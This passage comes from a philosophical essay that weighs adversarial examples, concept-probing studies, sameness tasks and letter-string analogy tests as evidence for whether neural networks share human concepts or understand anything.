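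Boge thinks that networks have "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. A proxy works as well as a concept would on a certain set of tasks but fails at some task outside that set. The difference shows in missing links to other concepts. For example, a network might learn to label dogs without connecting "dog" to "leg", "fur" and "ears". Boge includes adversarial examples among the evidence for this view, but says that he has not settled the matter and that it may become easier to attribute concepts to systems that combine several kinds of input.

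The panda example is only indirect evidence about this sense of understanding, because the classifier's task did not involve inference. Even with an unaltered photograph, it could not have answered whether pandas eat bamboo. Freiesleben still argues from the error that the classifier has not learned which features matter most, because the animal's shape should outweigh even a texture that looks very gibbon-like to a classifier. A better example is a loan-scoring model that researchers fooled by changing an applicant's records, so that buying a bird made the applicant eligible. Anyone who understands credit knows that a pet does not make a borrower more reliable, whatever the statistics on pet owners show. The model had learned a correlation but not what causes people to repay.

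Adversarial examples are most informative about whether a machine divides the world into the same categories as people do. Freiesleben writes that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned "all and only human concepts". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) provides notation that makes this claim precise. If C_M is the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H is the set people use, then C_M \ C_H is the set of concepts the machine uses and people lack. The panda example and the relabelling experiment together are good evidence that this set is not empty for ordinary classifiers, at least if a useful faint pattern counts as a concept.

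Adversarial examples are not evidence that networks and people have no concepts in common. To look for shared concepts, researchers record a network's internal activity for pictures with and without some feature, find the direction in that activity that separates the two groups, and test whether moving along it changes the network's answers. Freiesleben reports that one classifier used colours such as red to recognise fire engines. The method can mislead, because a direction meant to represent "basketball" may only represent "orange" if the other pictures contain nothing orange. Still, he concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

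People may or may not be able to understand a concept in C_M \ C_H. The 2025 paper uses the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for what machines represent.

A critic who moves from "different categories" to "no understanding" still has to defend the extra premise that understanding requires recognising things as people do. Millière and Rathkopf call this step "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a language model can be competent at addition even if it adds numbers correctly by a method that no person uses. A model that had memorised a table of sums would not be competent, because it could not deal with new ones. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is, rather than by how closely it resembles a human one. This answers the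 stronger version of the critics' argument in principle, but it supports the claim that the panda classifier understands only a little, since a method is not very robust if a tiny change to the image can overturn its result.

### Better evidence than the pictures

Firestone also describes a failure that he thinks does show a deep difference. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge simple drawings of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other. But when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same, all nine did little or no better than chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

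The usual explanations don't account for the networks' failure to recognize sameness in these drawings. People did better than the networks, so poor human eyesight can't explain the difference, and both had the same two answers to choose from. Ducklings and some insects can do similar tasks, so the drawings did not simply suit human habits. Nobody had computed the drawings to fool the networks. The failure also suggests that the networks lack a particular concept, "same", whereas the misclassified panda does not point to a specific missing concept. However, the result is about the convolutional networks of 2018, and Firestone notes that other designs might do better.

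Mitchell has since tested language models with letter puzzles, in an exchange that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Taylor Webb and his colleagues had found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as working out what happens to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Mitchell and Lewis took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. An experiment can decide between these explanations by giving the model a reliable way to count and seeing whether the drop remains. Arguments about adversarial pictures seldom produce such a clear test.

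Critics could also look inside the network. Freiesleben proposes that part of a network represents a concept only if it activates for instances of the concept and removing it takes away the concept's function. Researchers have found units that seem to respond to things such as aeroplanes, but even the best matches he discusses overlapped by only about 30% with the image regions where people saw the concept. Removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average and 50% in one extreme case. These results count against the idea that single units store human concepts, but they do not show that the concepts are absent, because a network could spread each one across many units.
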